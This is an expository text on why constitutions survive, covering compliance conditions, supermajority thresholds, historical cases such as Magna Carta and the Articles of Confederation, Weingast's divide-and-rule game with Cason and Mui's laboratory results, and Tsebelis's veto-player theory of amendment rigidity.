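A rule can make both parties more willing to obey if it prevents losses larger than the winner's gains. Suppose that without the rule the winner gets 10 per term, including 2 from seizing property worth 6 to the loser. Complying is then worth −2.4 to the loser and 42.4 to the winner. If the rule stops the seizures, the winner gets 8 per term and the loser 0, and the values of complying rise to 28.8 for the loser and 51.2 for the winner. The winner also gains, because it may lose the next election. The value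 of fighting is unchanged if a victorious rebel could still seize property.

Such protection goes to groups that could do damage, whether or not they deserve it. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that the US clause on government seizure of property lowered the stakes for property owners, including slaveholders. The bargain did nothing for the slaves, who had no power to disrupt it. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, claim that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, with slavery as the exception.

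Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, go further and claim that all successful constitutions limit the stakes of power. They conclude that people who favour majority rule should accept some limits on it, since a constitution that quickly fails benefits nobody. The claim about stakes is hard to test unless researchers measure the stakes separately from survival. Otherwise, they may infer that the stakes were low just because the constitution lasted.

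Przeworski doubts that constitutional limits are needed. In Przeworski (2005), *Democracy as an equilibrium*, parties propose how to redistribute income, and the loser of the election decides whether to accept the result or fight for dictatorship. He finds that democracy is secure in rich countries because people there have too much to lose by turning against it. Winners limit redistribution voluntarily, so democracy can last without a constitution. In the example above, a winner facing a loser with a 0.7 chance of winning a fight would also be wise to give up 2 per term without being required to. But the loser must believe that the winner will still do so next term, which is a commitment problem. A rule that both sides expect to hold could make the offer easier to believe.

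### When a threshold raises the stakes

A threshold that protects a minority in ordinary times can stop a country from dealing with a crisis. Mittal and Weingast therefore add that a constitution must be able to adapt. They call this adaptive efficiency and regard ordinary lawmaking as the main way to achieve it. Their remaining condition is that citizens agree well enough on what counts as a violation to act together against it.

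Suppose a crisis halves the benefits in the example, so the winner gets 4 per term and the loser 1. A minority blocks the remedy, but a party that seized power could apply it and get the full 10. At a cost of 30, the loser now fights if its chance of winning is above 0.51, compared with 0.72 before the crisis. The governing party overrides if its own chance is above 0.59, compared with 0.88. The range in which both obey shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 10. Without the supermajority rule, a simple majority could have passed the remedy, and the range would have stayed at 60 points.

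The United States began with a rule of this kind. Under the Articles of Confederation, its first national constitution, all thirteen state legislatures had to approve any amendment, so a single state was a blocking minority. Congress could not tax and depended on the states for money, but each state gained by leaving the others to pay. When Congress asked for a 5 per cent duty on imports, Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat the proposal. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how problems with war debts, British trade restrictions and the western lands built up while no amendment passed.

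Until early 1786, reformers thought gradual amendment was prudent, but by the end of that year they were desperate enough to consider replacing the whole system. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 then abandoned the Articles and wrote a new ratification rule that required approval by conventions in only nine states. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the case for a convention might never have succeeded if even one of the earlier amendments had passed. The unanimity rule may therefore have helped bring about its own removal, though without a war. A more violent example is France in 1851, where the president used force after a minority in the Assembly blocked constitutional revision.

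Another danger, according to Helmke and Paine (2022), is that rules that solved one problem may persist after circumstances have changed, and the people who benefit from them can then use them to undermine democracy. On this view, a strong rule can encourage democratic erosion. The blocking minority that a threshold was meant to protect may be the group that wants to escape majority control.

### Magna Carta and the settlement of 1688–89

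The English settlement of 1688–89 is a standard example of limits on royal power that held. King James II fled after William of Orange landed with an army, and Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarizes Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that a ruler can make a promise believable by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting constraints that prevent the ruler from breaking it. They think the first method rarely works, because shortage of money eventually drives rulers to break agreements. In their view, England succeeded through the second, with a central role for Parliament and judges independent of the Crown.

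The compliance condition helps explain why William obeyed Parliament. He needed taxes for a war with France, and Parliament could supply them. Defying Parliament would have put that money at risk, and James had just shown that a king could lose his throne. Supporters of James's family rejected the settlement and rebelled in 1715 and 1745, but they lost both times. North and Weingast's article started a large literature on whether such limits let governments borrow more cheaply. Beach describes that literature's central question as whether limits that a state imposes on itself are credible. Cheaper borrowing would be evidence that lenders believed the Crown's promises, but kings could have obeyed Parliament even if lenders had been slow to believe they would.

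Magna Carta is harder to interpret. King John accepted it in June 1215 after rebellious barons had seized London. It limited his power to tax, fine and imprison people, and it set up a court of 25 barons, chosen by the rebels, that could seize his property if he broke its terms. About three months later, the two sides were at war again. After John died in 1216, guardians acting for his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without the baronial court that year and again in 1217. In 1225 Henry reissued it himself, in return for a tax to defend his lands in France.

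Leeson and Suarez argue that Magna Carta became self-enforcing only in its later reissues. The original benefited barons, clergy, knights and towns, so all of them had reason to defend it. But it was vague at important points. It required the king to return property he had taken "unjustly", for example, but didn't define the word. Few people outside a handful of communities heard its contents. It also left John so little authority that he preferred risking his throne to accepting it. The reissues were clearer, officials publicised them better, and the king got something in exchange.

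The usual explanation for Magna Carta's success is that English nobles and clergy had long experience of governing by council, since Richard I spent much of his reign abroad and Henry III was a child, and were ready to defend their role. Leeson and Suarez object that much of this experience came before 1215, yet the original charter still failed. They add that if the regent, himself a noble, had been protecting nobles' interests, he would hardly have removed the clauses that most favoured them.

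These points weaken the usual explanation but do not refute it. In 1215 the king was an adult with an army, while in 1216 and 1217 the king was a child who could not have defied anyone. Leeson and Suarez also classified the two versions knowing which had failed. Several later kings reconfirmed the charter, which could mean that they accepted it or that their subjects had to keep making them promise. The evidence is better on the narrower point about the court of 25 barons. The barons added it to make the charter enforceable, but it took so much from John that it gave him another reason to fight.

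### What constitutional survival can show

Alberts and colleagues estimate that half of democratic constitutions dating from between 1789 and 2005 last no longer than sixteen years. Elkins and colleagues studied all independent states, not only democracies, and estimate that more than half of constitutions end within twenty years. They counted 792 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. New constitutions had replaced 518 of these, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

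If every democratic constitution faced the same yearly risk of failure, with a half-life of sixteen years, only about one in 12,000 would reach the age of 217, as the US constitution had by 2006. Constitutions therefore almost certainly differ in that risk. The calculation does not show which features make the difference, and wealth or geography may partly explain why some constitutions survive.

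The figures also measure how long a document lasts. Mittal and Weingast describe the sixteen years as the lifespan of the median democracy, but a democracy can replace its constitution and remain a democracy, as France did in 1958. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as replaced when people change it without following its own amendment procedure. South Korea thoroughly rewrote its constitution through amendments, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Only about half of all replacements took effect within three years of a change of regime. A ruler may also ignore a constitution for years while it remains formally in force.

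Elkins and colleagues use a version of the compliance condition to explain why constitutions survive. A leader compares the value of staying within the constitution with the value of breaking it, and a crisis can change which is greater. Leaders who decide to exceed their powers can either amend or reinterpret the text, or suspend or replace it. Their choice depends on how strongly others will enforce the existing rules and how easy those rules are to change.

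Their statistical results fit this account. Wars and other crises make constitutions more likely to fail, flexible amendment procedures make them less likely to, and good design can add decades to a constitution's life. The finding about amendment supports the worry that high thresholds block urgent change. But a constitution may also survive because leaders find it easy to amend in their own favour. In that case the document lasts but its limits on them disappear, so a constitution's long life is weak evidence that it bound anyone.

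The effect of a threshold is also hard to separate from that of the politics that produced it. *Constitutional Change and Democratization (2018)* finds that liberal democracy improves most when several political forces cooperate in adopting a new constitution. It argues that dispersed power makes such cooperation possible and gives opposition parties and citizens the means to enforce constitutional limits. The improvement should be larger in the early years, while the balance between the founding parties remains stable. Evenly matched parties may be more likely both to agree on a supermajority rule and to obey whatever rule they adopt. A researcher comparing survival rates could then attribute to the threshold an effect that came from the balance of power.

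The quantities in the compliance condition are hard to observe. There are no published figures for a party's chance of winning a civil war, and incumbents who would refuse to leave may make sure that they never officially lose. Bas and Stone point out that we may know for certain that an incumbent lost only if the incumbent steps down, so they use other information to estimate the probability that a leader would step down after losing. For Vladimir Putin, they put it at 0.36 in 2000 and 0.44 in 2004. Neither election tested these estimates, so they depend on the model and on how closely Russia resembles the countries where leaders did lose.

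## Coordination among citizens and factions

A party deciding whether to fight over a lost election has to estimate what it could lose, which depends largely on how many people would resist. Those people have to make a similar estimate, because each of them is safer resisting in a crowd than alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. He adds that citizens' interests differ and a ruler can exploit the difference, which makes coordination harder.

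### Two groups and a ruler

Weingast's game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The payoffs below are based on Weingast's and come from a laboratory experiment in Cason and Mui's *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012).

The ruler moves first. He can respect both groups, take wealth from both, or take wealth from one and give the other a share. After seeing his choice, each group decides whether to challenge him or acquiesce, without knowing what the other will do. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join it, and each group that challenges loses 1 either way. A group whose wealth he takes loses 6, but half of that is wasted, so he gains only 3. If he gives the other group a share, it gets 1 of those 3.

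| What the ruler does | Payoffs to ruler, A and B if both groups acquiesce | If only A challenges | If both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A and pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler takes from both groups, so both want him stopped. If B challenges him, A gets 7 by challenging too and 2 by acquiescing. If B acquiesces, A gets 1 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing. A therefore does better to challenge if it thinks the chance of B challenging is above one in six, which means the groups need only a little confidence in each other to stop him.

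A ruler who takes from A and pays B is much safer. B gets 9 by acquiescing and only 7 by joining a successful challenge, so it has no selfish reason to help A. A expects this and also acquiesces, because protesting alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 1. The ruler ends up with 8, compared with 6 for respecting both groups. If the players meet only once and care only about their own payoffs, the ruler always takes from one of the groups. When he takes from A and pays B, B gains 1 and A loses 6, and the combined payoff of all three falls from 22 to 19.

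The result can change if the same players expect to interact repeatedly. In Weingast's good equilibrium, each group challenges every transgression, including those that benefit it, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever fails to challenge one, cooperation ends and the ruler takes from both groups from then on.

Suppose the ruler takes from A and offers B a share. B gets 9 this period and 2 in every later one if it accepts, or 7 this period and 8 in every later one if it challenges him. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting is worth 27 and challenging is worth 79. B does better to challenge as long as its discount factor is above one-quarter. The ruler expects both groups to challenge any attempt to take from either, so he takes from neither and no protest is needed.

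However, the same players, with the same payoffs and patience, can also reach an equilibrium in which the ruler takes from A in every period, whatever has happened before, and the groups acquiesce unless he takes from both. None of the three gains by changing course alone. A would lower its own payoff with a futile protest, B would give up income to help a group that is not going to act, and the ruler would give up 2 per period. The ruler and B prefer this equilibrium to the good one, so only A has a reason to want to leave it.

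### What keeps the favoured group loyal

In the good equilibrium, B defends A because it fears being next. That fear weakens if B trusts the ruler to keep paying. But the ruler may no longer need B once he has crushed A, so he has a commitment problem. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader recruits supporters more easily if he organises them into a court that could bring him down. Such a court limits the ruler, but it protects his supporters and may leave group A as exposed as before. A ruler's bad reputation helps the constitution by making it harder for him to buy allies.

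Cason and Mui point out that repetition helps the ruler too. If B challenges him on A's behalf, he can make B the next victim and offer A the share, so B has to consider whether A would defend B in turn. Some people may dislike a ruler's abuses enough to give up income to stop them, while others care only about their own payoffs. If B can't tell which kind A is, B may keep quiet even when B is of the first kind, because if A is selfish, B will have given up a payoff of 9 for one of 2 without gaining an ally.

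In the 300-seat chamber, the president has 190 votes and needs 200. Suppose the 110 opponents belong to two parties, one with 60 seats and one with 50. The president can stay within the law by winning over ten members of either party, or can declare that 190 votes are enough and offer the 50-member party some ministries if it keeps its supporters at home. The threshold determines how many votes the president must win to act lawfully, but it doesn't affect how much the president must offer the 50-member party to stay quiet, which depends on how much that party fears being the next target.

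### A coordination device or a contract

Russell Hardin, in his 1989 essay *Why a Constitution?*, and Peter Ordeshook, in his 1992 article *Constitutional Stability*, argued that a constitution is better understood as a coordination device than as a contract among those who live under it, as people often describe it. The parties to a contract exchange promises that each may later want to break, so they usually rely on a court to enforce them. No such court stands above a constitution. On Hardin and Ordeshook's view, people follow it much as drivers keep to the right, because everyone else does and anyone who departs from the practice alone ends up worse off.

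Hardly anyone alive has agreed to the US constitution the way a tenant agrees to a lease, yet most Americans act on it. This is hard to explain if the constitution is a contract, but coordination explains it. Drivers who grew up in France likewise keep to the right without ever having signed an agreement to do so.

Unlike drivers, who have no reason to care which side of the road everyone uses, group B has a reason to prefer one arrangement, because it gets 9 under one and 8 under the other. Weingast describes the policing of rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries that people find hard to resolve without some central guidance. In his game, a constitution has to coordinate the groups and also leave B with enough to lose. Marletta combines the two ideas in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown*, where he describes breakdown as a rational exit from an implicit contract.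 He argues that a constitution stops working as a coordination device once political actors think they no longer benefit from complying.

Someone who sees a constitution as a contract will ask whether each side is still getting what it was promised, while someone who sees it as a coordination device will also ask whether people still expect one another to defend it. Those expectations can collapse even when everyone's payoffs stay the same. If A comes to believe B would take the ruler's money, A stops defending B, and B then has good reason to take it.

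### Agreeing on what counts as wrong

To punish a ruler together, people have to agree on which acts deserve punishment. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticise two common explanations of why law works. One relies on a government able to punish offenders, which assumes that the problem of building such a government is already solved. The other relies on people's natural taste for fairness or obeying rules, but doesn't explain where that taste comes from.

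Hadfield and Weingast's model starts from ordinary people who punish wrongdoers by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputation. These people need an incentive to take part and a common public standard for which conduct to punish. An institution that can state and revise this standard turns their separate punishments into something like law. The model predicts that this works only if the institution has qualities including openness, stability, universality and clarity. Hadfield and Weingast say they do not yet know how to create legal order where none exists.

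The standard also has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A citizen who is sure that the president has broken the law, but thinks the neighbours haven't noticed, probably won't protest. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, apply this idea to administrators who receive unlawful orders. They argue that well-publicised human rights laws shape what each administrator expects the others to do.

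### Is two-thirds a good focal point?

A focal point is a visible feature that lets people predict one another's choices without agreeing beforehand. Two friends who lose each other in a museum, with no phones, may both go back to the entrance. This works as long as each expects the other to think of the entrance, even if it isn't the best place to wait.

In some respects, a voting threshold is a good way to coordinate citizens and factions. If an amendment needs 200 votes and gets 190, the president's supporters and opponents can both see, without legal training, that it has failed. Two-thirds is also easy to remember, while a 63 per cent rule would serve the same legal purpose but might be harder to rally around. As in Fearon's model of elections, it doesn't matter much that the fraction is arbitrary.

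A supermajority rule draws a less clear line when people disagree about what should be counted. India's princely purses bill failed on a two-thirds rule that applied to members present and voting, and a chamber with many absentees can meet that threshold with far fewer votes than two-thirds of its full membership. Ethiopians disputed whether "all State Councils" included a region without a working council. Japan's government avoided a count altogether by reinterpreting Article 9 instead of amending it. In any of these disputes, citizens have to form a view on the legal question and then guess how other citizens have answered it.

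Uncertainty of this kind grows quickly with the number of groups that have to act. Suppose that stopping the president takes three groups, and that each faces the same payoffs as when the ruler takes from everyone. Each group will challenge only if it thinks the chance that both others will join is greater than one in six. If the president declares that 190 is two-thirds of 300, each group might put the chance of any other group objecting at 0.9. The chance that both others join is then 0.81, as long as their decisions are independent. If the president instead gets a court to rule that the change was an ordinary law and never needed 200 votes, each group might put the chance at 0.4. The chance that both others join falls to 0.16, slightly under one in six, and no group challenges. This can happen even if many people in every group think the ruling is wrong.

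Emergencies make it even harder to tell when a government has violated the constitution. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, use Weingast's image of constitutional standards as "red lines" that coordinate opposition. They cite Turkey, where in their account the executive used emergency law to remove inconvenient members of parliament and the constitutional court on made-up charges. A government that removes enough opponents can reach a supermajority without misreporting the vote count. The public would have to judge whether the emergency was real and whether the charges were true, but the government has most of the information on both questions.

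Naqvi and colleagues assume in their model that everyone can see a violation clearly, which they admit is an idealisation. They cite the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg, who suggest that clear violations are the exception when constitutions decay, partly because constitutional norms are elastic. A ruler who understands Weingast's game will choose an ambiguous violation over a clear one. If so, a threshold may look more effective than it is, because rulers avoid the violations it would catch.

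Courts can sometimes change which government actions people treat as violations. Naqvi and colleagues cite the 2017 US executive order that barred citizens of seven countries from entering. Courts blocked it, and the government gave in without taking that dispute to the Supreme Court. Such a ruling gives people who disagree about the law a single public event to react to. The same mechanism also helps a president whose allies sit on the court, because their ruling gives hesitant supporters a reason to think nothing is wrong.

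Drafters can also replace some of these judgments with vote counts. A constitution could have every emergency lapse after thirty days unless two-thirds of all elected members vote to renew it, with members removed during the emergency still counted in the total. The president could still lie about the emergency, but would need those votes to extend it beyond thirty days.

### Resistance in the laboratory

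Historical cases rarely show what would have happened if people had been able to talk to each other, or if the ruler had not known who opposed him. Cason and Mui varied both conditions in the laboratory. They ran 42 sessions with students at Monash and Purdue universities and added data from their earlier study, for a total of 522 participants. In each group of three, one person played the leader and two played responders, with the payoffs in the table above. The instructions used neutral language, so "Person 1" chose among four "earnings squares", and Persons 2 and 3 chose X or Y. Participants earned money, typically 25 to 40 US dollars at Purdue.

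Some participants got new partners every period, which comes closest to playing the game once. Others stayed together for 50 periods, for eight periods, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In some sessions, the responders could also send each other a private message before deciding, stating whether they intended to challenge. The message committed them to nothing, and the leader could not see it. These are the results after the first 20 periods, when people had learned the game:

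| How long groups stayed together | Leader transgressed, no messages | Leader transgressed, with messages | Both responders challenged divide-and-rule, no messages | Both challenged, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 50 periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Eight periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die showed 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

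Early in a session, the two responders usually resisted successfully when a leader took from both. Leaders soon learned to divide them, and after the first ten periods more than 95 per cent of transgressions were attempts to divide and rule. Repetition alone reduced transgressions less than Weingast's good equilibrium might suggest. Only groups that stayed together for all 50 periods had a clearly lower transgression rate than groups that met once, and their leaders still transgressed about two-thirds of the time.

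Messages helped with every kind of grouping, although the evidence is weaker for the eight-period groups. Their effect depended heavily on who sent them. Across the four treatments with messages, the responders never resisted together in the 461 cases where neither had announced a challenge. They did so in 25 of 1,107 cases (about 2 per cent) when only the victim had announced one, in 19 per cent when only the favoured responder had, and in 59 per cent when both had. Everyone already expects the victim to object, so others learn little from the victim's message. Similarly, in a legislature, the public would probably learn more from a protest by ten members of the president's own party than from one by all 110 opponents.

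Leaders also retaliated. In nine of the eight-period games that ended up dominated by transgression, only the favoured responder had resisted in the first period. In eight of those nine, the leader made that person the next victim. Cason and Mui then ran sessions in which they shuffled the responders' labels every period, so the leader could not tell who had resisted before. Without any messages, the share of favoured responders who challenged rose from 12.8 to 30.2 per cent, and successful joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

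In an open supermajority vote, members of the president's party who vote no show the public that resistance has support on both sides, but they also show the president whom to punish. A secret ballot protects them, and the total still shows that some of the president's allies voted against the president, but the opposition does not know which ones it can rely on. Secret ballots also make it easier for the president to buy off opponents without their voters finding out, so neither method is safer in general.

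Transgression rates varied widely between sessions. In the 50-period groups with messages, leaders transgressed 10 per cent of the time in one session and 94 per cent in another, under identical rules and payoffs. One would expect such variation in a game with several equilibria, and it makes the average rates a poor guide to what any particular society would do.

Cason and Mui also found, in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, that non-binding messages reduced transgression even in a one-off game, an effect that would not occur if players were purely selfish. In their *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when people could communicate freely rather than choose from fixed messages. In a further study, they replaced each individual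 with a group that had to decide together, and found the same rates of transgression and resistance. This mildly supports applying the results to parties and unions, which also decide collectively.

Still, the leader in these experiments had no police. Challenging him cost a small sum, and two people were enough to bring him down. A real ruler can make protest more dangerous and try to read citizens' messages. Cason and Mui infer that rulers have good reason to monitor private conversation, citing China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names. AI could make such surveillance far cheaper. Cason and Mui also think authoritarian governments distrust cafés and religious meetings that have no political purpose because people who meet regularly learn whom they can trust.

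### When the favoured group is the ruler's own party

In a democracy, group B is often the president's voters. When the president breaks a rule, they share in the gains by getting policies and judges they like, while the other party's voters bear most of the loss. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik measured how much this matters in their 2020 study *Democracy in America?*. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also took a position that violated a democratic principle, such as ignoring court rulings.

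Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 per cent of their vote share on average. In match-ups that resembled real elections, with typical combinations of party and policy, the loss fell to about 3.5 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of respondents were willing to desert their own party's candidate over such a position if that meant voting for the other party. Voters were less willing to punish the candidate when they were stronger partisans or when the two candidates' platforms were further apart.

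The results fit the payoffs in Weingast's game. A voter who deserts the party's candidate gives up tax cuts or health spending now for a protection that may matter only later. The further apart the parties are, the more the voter gives up. Partisans should therefore be more willing to defend the rules against their own leader when something lowers the stakes of an election, such as a supermajority rule that protects what each side cares about most.

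These were hypothetical choices in a survey, and people may behave differently when a real president refuses to leave. The figures are also less bleak than they first appear, because a few partisans who desert their candidate can change the result of a close election. They do not need to coordinate, since each vote counts whatever the others do. Between elections, stopping a president who overrides a supermajority threshold takes strikes, protests and refusals to obey, and a lone deserter can achieve very little. A democracy could therefore have enough principled partisans to defeat an undemocratic candidate but too few to stop a sitting president.

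### Who stopped presidents from staying on

In the term-limit survey by Mila Versteeg and colleagues, when presidents failed to stay in office past their term limits, the reason was usually widespread popular resistance. A court ruled against such an attempt only once.

A clear rule doesn't guarantee that enough people will defend it. Most of the attempts to amend presidential term limits succeeded, even though a term limit ought to be an unusually good focal point. The president must leave office on a known date, everyone can see whether that has happened, and ambitious members of the president's own party have a personal reason to want the job vacant.

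The route a president chose may have affected how easily opponents could organise. An amendment needs a public proposal and a vote on a known day, which gives opponents a time and place to gather. A court can rule without warning, and its ruling makes the president's actions appear lawful. This could be one reason amendments failed more often than court cases. But presidents with obedient courts probably also face weaker parties and unions, and an amendment might have passed just as easily there.

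## Veto players and the independence of their consent

A president who wants a third term may need the approval of a legislature, a court and voters in a referendum. Political scientists call these actors veto players. George Tsebelis, who developed most of the theory, applies it to constitutional amendments in *Changing the Rules* (2025). His chapter *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* defines veto players as those whose agreement is needed to change the constitutional status quo.

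Institutional veto players get their veto from the constitution, as do a second chamber, a president who must sign an amendment, and the voters in a compulsory referendum. Partisan veto players get theirs from party politics. In many parliamentary countries, the parties in a coalition act only when all of them agree, so each is a partisan veto player (Ganghof and Eppner 2016, *Equilibrium Veto Players*). Soldiers and officials who refuse orders can also stop a president, although no constitution lists them among the bodies that must consent.

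Counting the bodies named in a constitution can overstate the number of real vetoes. If one disciplined party controls both chambers, the second will pass whatever the first passes. Tsebelis therefore uses an absorption rule, which leaves out any veto player that adds no obstacle of its own, so two chambers with the same party composition count as one. Mexico's constitution requires two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of the states to approve an amendment. Before 1994, however, a single party, the PRI, held the qualified majority and could amend the text at will.

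### Which provisions a majority can change

Tsebelis defines the core of a constitution as the provisions that nobody can amend, given the rules and what the actors want. Suppose seven legislators disagree about the length of the presidential term. The first wants one year, the second two, and so on up to seven, and each prefers a term closer to their own ideal.

If four of the seven legislators can change the term, the core is the middle legislator's preferred term, four years. A three-year term is not stable, because legislators 4 to 7 will vote to lengthen it. At four years, three legislators want a longer term and three want a shorter one, so neither side has the four votes to change it.

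If an amendment needs five votes, a three-year term is safe, because only four legislators want it longer and two want it shorter. Any term between three and five years is safe for the same reason. A two-year term is not, because legislators 3 to 7 provide the five votes to extend it. The core therefore runs from the third legislator's preferred term to the fifth's. With six votes required, it runs from the second's to the sixth's.

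In general, with *n* voters and a threshold of *q*, the core runs from voter *n* − *q* + 1 to voter *q*, counting from one end of the line. The blocking minority also has *n* − *q* + 1 members. In the 300-seat chamber with a two-thirds rule, the core runs from the 101st member to the 200th.

The members at the edges of the core matter most when opinion shifts. Suppose legislators 5, 6 and 7 decide they want terms of ten years or more, legislator 3 moves from three years to three and a half, and legislators 1 and 2 do not move. Under the five-vote rule, a three-year term can now rise, but only to three and a half years, because legislator 3 would reject anything longer. Under the six-vote rule, a two-year term cannot rise at all, because legislator 2 has not moved. A president who wants a longer term therefore gains nothing by persuading legislators who already support one to want an even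 longer term.

Absorption can be seen on the same line. If a second chamber whose own core runs from four years to six is added under the five-vote rule, the joint core grows to cover three years to six, because both chambers must agree. But if the second chamber's members have the same preferences as the first's, the core does not change. Nor does it change if the added veto player is a president who prefers four years, since that president would accept any change that moved an extreme term towards the middle.

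Tsebelis concludes from this that adding a veto player never shrinks the core, though it may leave the core unchanged. He also concludes that adding an alternative route to amendment never enlarges the core, because a provision is then safe only if every route protects it. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in 2010 that a government without the required majority in parliament might be tempted to use a referendum, where a simple majority is usually enough.

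Real amendments often combine several questions, such as the length of the term and the powers of the court. With two questions, simple majority rule usually has no core, meaning that whatever the current arrangement, some majority would prefer another package. A leader who controls the agenda can therefore keep looking for one. In Tsebelis's seven-member example, a core exists when five votes are required but not when four are enough. A supermajority rule can thus protect an arrangement that majority rule would leave permanently open to challenge.

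The core comes from a branch of game theory that assumes people can enforce their agreements. We can use it to identify the amendments that the procedure allows, but not to determine whether a president who lacks the votes will accept the result.

### Do harder rules produce fewer amendments?

On this theory, constitutions with demanding amendment rules should change less often. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested this on 790 current and past constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They examined whether features of the amendment procedure, such as the size of the majority and the number of bodies that had to approve, affected how often countries amended their constitutions. None of these features had a statistically significant effect, and several of the estimated effects were the opposite of what the theory predicts.

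A better predictor was what Ginsburg and Melton call amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the issue. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. They also recognised that party politics matters. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review of their work, quotes their example of two countries with the same procedure. In one, a dominant party amends regularly, while in the other, various small parties mostly oppose amendment.

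Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects to measuring culture by the amendment rate under the old constitution, because that rate is an earlier value of the outcome to be explained. Including it tends to exaggerate the effect of the past and hide the effect of the rules, especially if a country carries its old amendment procedure into its new constitution.

In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Albert points out that if amendment culture is measured by how often a country amended its previous constitution, the United States has a fossilised one, because the Articles of Confederation were never amended. But amending the Articles required unanimity, so the lack of amendments may be due to the strict procedure. Ginsburg and Melton's study failed to find that strict procedures have this effect.

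Tsebelis built an index of rigidity for 94 democracies by adding up the thresholds an amendment must meet in each elected body. Greece requires three-fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in another, with an election in between, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. Adjustments of 0.01 allow for features such as a compulsory delay.

For a second chamber, he instead multiplies the threshold by one plus the distance between the two chambers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each party's share of seats. For Germany the distance is 0.281 and the threshold is two-thirds, which gives about 0.85. If each party has the same share of seats in both chambers, the distance is zero and the second chamber adds nothing.

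Across the 94 countries the average score was 0.88, and the average country amended its constitution about once every four years. More rigid constitutions were amended less often. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity was associated with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in amendment frequency (standardised coefficient −0.335, *p* = 0.0003). The relationship is modest, since with a single explanatory variable a coefficient of that size accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment frequency between countries.

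Tsebelis argues that a simple average understates the effect of rigidity. High rigidity prevents amendments, but politicians who could easily amend a constitution may be content with the text. He therefore expected flexible constitutions to differ widely in how often they changed and rigid ones to differ little. A statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data better. It fitted best for important amendments, which he identified by asking experts on each country to rate them. Some countries had only one expert, so the ratings are the weakest part of the evidence.

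Tsebelis's 2025 book extends the sample to 103 democracies by admitting countries with slightly lower democracy scores. He also repeated the tests with stricter definitions of democracy, the strictest of which left 35 countries, and reports that the result held. Other researchers remain divided. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies that found rigid rules reduce amendment and four that found no effect. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, which covers up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, found more amendments in individualistic cultures and in those more comfortable with uncertainty.

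Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where the text may have little influence on anyone. Tsebelis left them out because he wanted countries whose governments respect the constitution. The two results could therefore both be right. Tsebelis's finding shows that stricter rules slow amendment where governments already obey them. It can't show whether powerful actors will obey the rules, because he selected for governments that do.

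His index also does not account for whether the same party leads both chambers. Suppose one party holds 70 per cent of the lower house and 90 per cent of the upper house, and a single rival holds the remaining seats. The distance between the chambers is about 0.28, so a two-thirds rule scores about 0.85, the same as Germany, even though the larger party could amend the constitution alone.

Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, comes closer by counting the veto players that the party system and the decision rule produce together. Countries with more veto players were less likely to amend in a given legislative period, even when Mussel controlled for the decision rule. Among American states where amending required support from both parties, amendments were more likely where the largest party held a larger share of seats.

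### What makes consent independent

Two veto players can want different things and still give way to the same pressure. A socialist senate leader and a conservative chief justice may agree on nothing, but if the same intelligence service has damaging files on both, one person may be able to obtain both votes. Conversely, two parties may share a programme, so that Tsebelis would absorb one into the other on most issues, yet one may refuse to help the other's leader stay in office for life.

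Veto players are independent if nobody can command their consent and one player's yielding does not make the others yield. A senator fails the first condition if a party leader decides who may stand for re-election. A provincial governor with a secure post may meet the first condition but fail the second by giving in as soon as the neighbouring governors do.

Suppose an amendment needs the consent of five veto players, and each has a 0.5 chance of yielding to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all five yield is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so the chance that at least one holds out and blocks the amendment is about 0.97. If the same person decides for all five, the chance of blocking it is 0.5, the same as with one veto player.

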